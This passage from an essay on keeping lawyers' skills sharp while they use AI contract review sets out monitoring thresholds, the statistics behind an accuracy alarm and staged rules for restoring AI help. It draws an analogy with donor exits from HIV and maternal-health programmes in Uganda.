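| Monthly | Hours of unaided practice | An average below 2 of the 4 planned hours |
| Monthly | Overrides: how many errors planted in the AI's work the lawyers correct | A fall of 10 percentage points from the usual rate |
| Monthly | Requests for a colleague's help during unaided work | Twice the usual number, or none |
| After 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, then yearly | Unaided accuracy, time taken and clauses left unread | Accuracy 5 points below the level when training ended |
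| At any time | Serious errors that reach a client | One |

The monthly figures are leading signs, which may change before accuracy does. The loss of outreach in Uganda might have been one. These signs are easy to misread. Lawyers may override the AI less often because it has improved, so the firm counts only corrections of planted errors. A rise in requests for help may mean skills are fading or lawyers have become sensibly cautious. If the requests stop altogether, the lawyers may be asking another AI.

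As with the water points, the early accuracy tests look for quick failures and the yearly ones for slow decline.

**The 5-point threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed losses.** If each test contains 20 planted errors per lawyer, the group has 800 chances to find one. When true accuracy is 70% both times, the standard error of the change is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/800) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. A fall of 5 points would then happen by chance about 1.5% of the time, while a true fall of 8 points would cross the threshold about 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that the contracts in both tests are equally hard.

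The firm should compare each new score with the score from the end of training. If it compared each score only with the previous one, accuracy could fall by 3 points every time without setting off the alarm, even though it would be down 12 points after four tests.

The firm could then restore help in steps:

1. If a leading sign crosses its threshold, the firm looks for the cause and brings the next accuracy test forward.
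2. If accuracy crosses its threshold, or a serious error reaches a client, a senior lawyer starts checking unaided work before it goes out. The firm retests everyone with new contracts within two weeks.
3. If the retest confirms the fall, the lawyers practise for six weeks with an AI tutor that gives only hints, concentrating on the kinds of error they miss.
4. The tutor goes off after six weeks, and the firm tests again a month later. If accuracy is still low, the firm has to provide more practice or decide that the skill is no longer worth the cost.

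### Restoring help without undoing the exit

Uganda may be an example of Buchanan's dilemma. For *The sustainability of public health programs following donor transition*, Zakumumpa, Ssegujja and colleagues (2026) interviewed a health ministry official who thought the government had not replaced PEPFAR's money because it was counting on PEPFAR to come back. PEPFAR did come back to the two eastern districts. By 2023 it was supporting treatment for an estimated 93% of Ugandans with HIV, according to *Knowledge of HIV status in a rural Ugandan population*.

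Zakumumpa and colleagues compare this exit with an American project for mothers and newborns in western Uganda, which ran from 2012 to 2016. From the start, its staff repeatedly told local officials that it would end after five years. District governments hired many of its midwives and nurses, who were already on government pay scales. Officials said deaths of mothers and babies stayed down after the project closed.

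The clear ending may have helped, but the project had other advantages. New donors arrived, and politicians worried about maternal deaths because bereaved families vote. HIV care also needs more money year after year.

Baylor Uganda, which had run the maternal project, kept helping in a small way after the money ended. It serviced ambulances and laboratory equipment, and imported spare parts that the hospitals couldn't find locally. The hospitals still had to pay their own midwives. An organisation can therefore insist that others take over the work and still help them with particular problems.

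The law firm can do the same by publishing its rule for restoring help before the training ends. Help would return only because of a test result, not because of complaints or a busy month. It would be limited to hints and checking for a fixed period, and the lawyers would still have to review the contracts themselves.

**The rule also has to make practice worth the trouble.** Suppose a team's planned practice costs it 50 hours over a period, and skipping the practice gives it a 60% chance of failing the next test. If failure simply brings back full AI help, the team gains 50 hours by not practising. Suppose instead that a team that skipped practice and then fails has to do L hours of catch-up work. Practising is then the cheaper choice if

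50 < 0.6L

so L has to be more than about 83 hours. A team that practised as planned and still failed should get the help without the penalty, because otherwise the firm would be punishing people for the weakness of its own training.

The senior lawyer's checks should start at once in either case, because clients had no say in whether the team practised. In Uganda, patients suffered while the government waited for PEPFAR. The consequences of skipping practice should fall on whoever decided to skip it, so the firm should deduct the catch-up hours from the output it expects from the team's manager. If the lawyers have to make up the time in the evenings, a manager who cancels practice to meet a deadline loses nothing.
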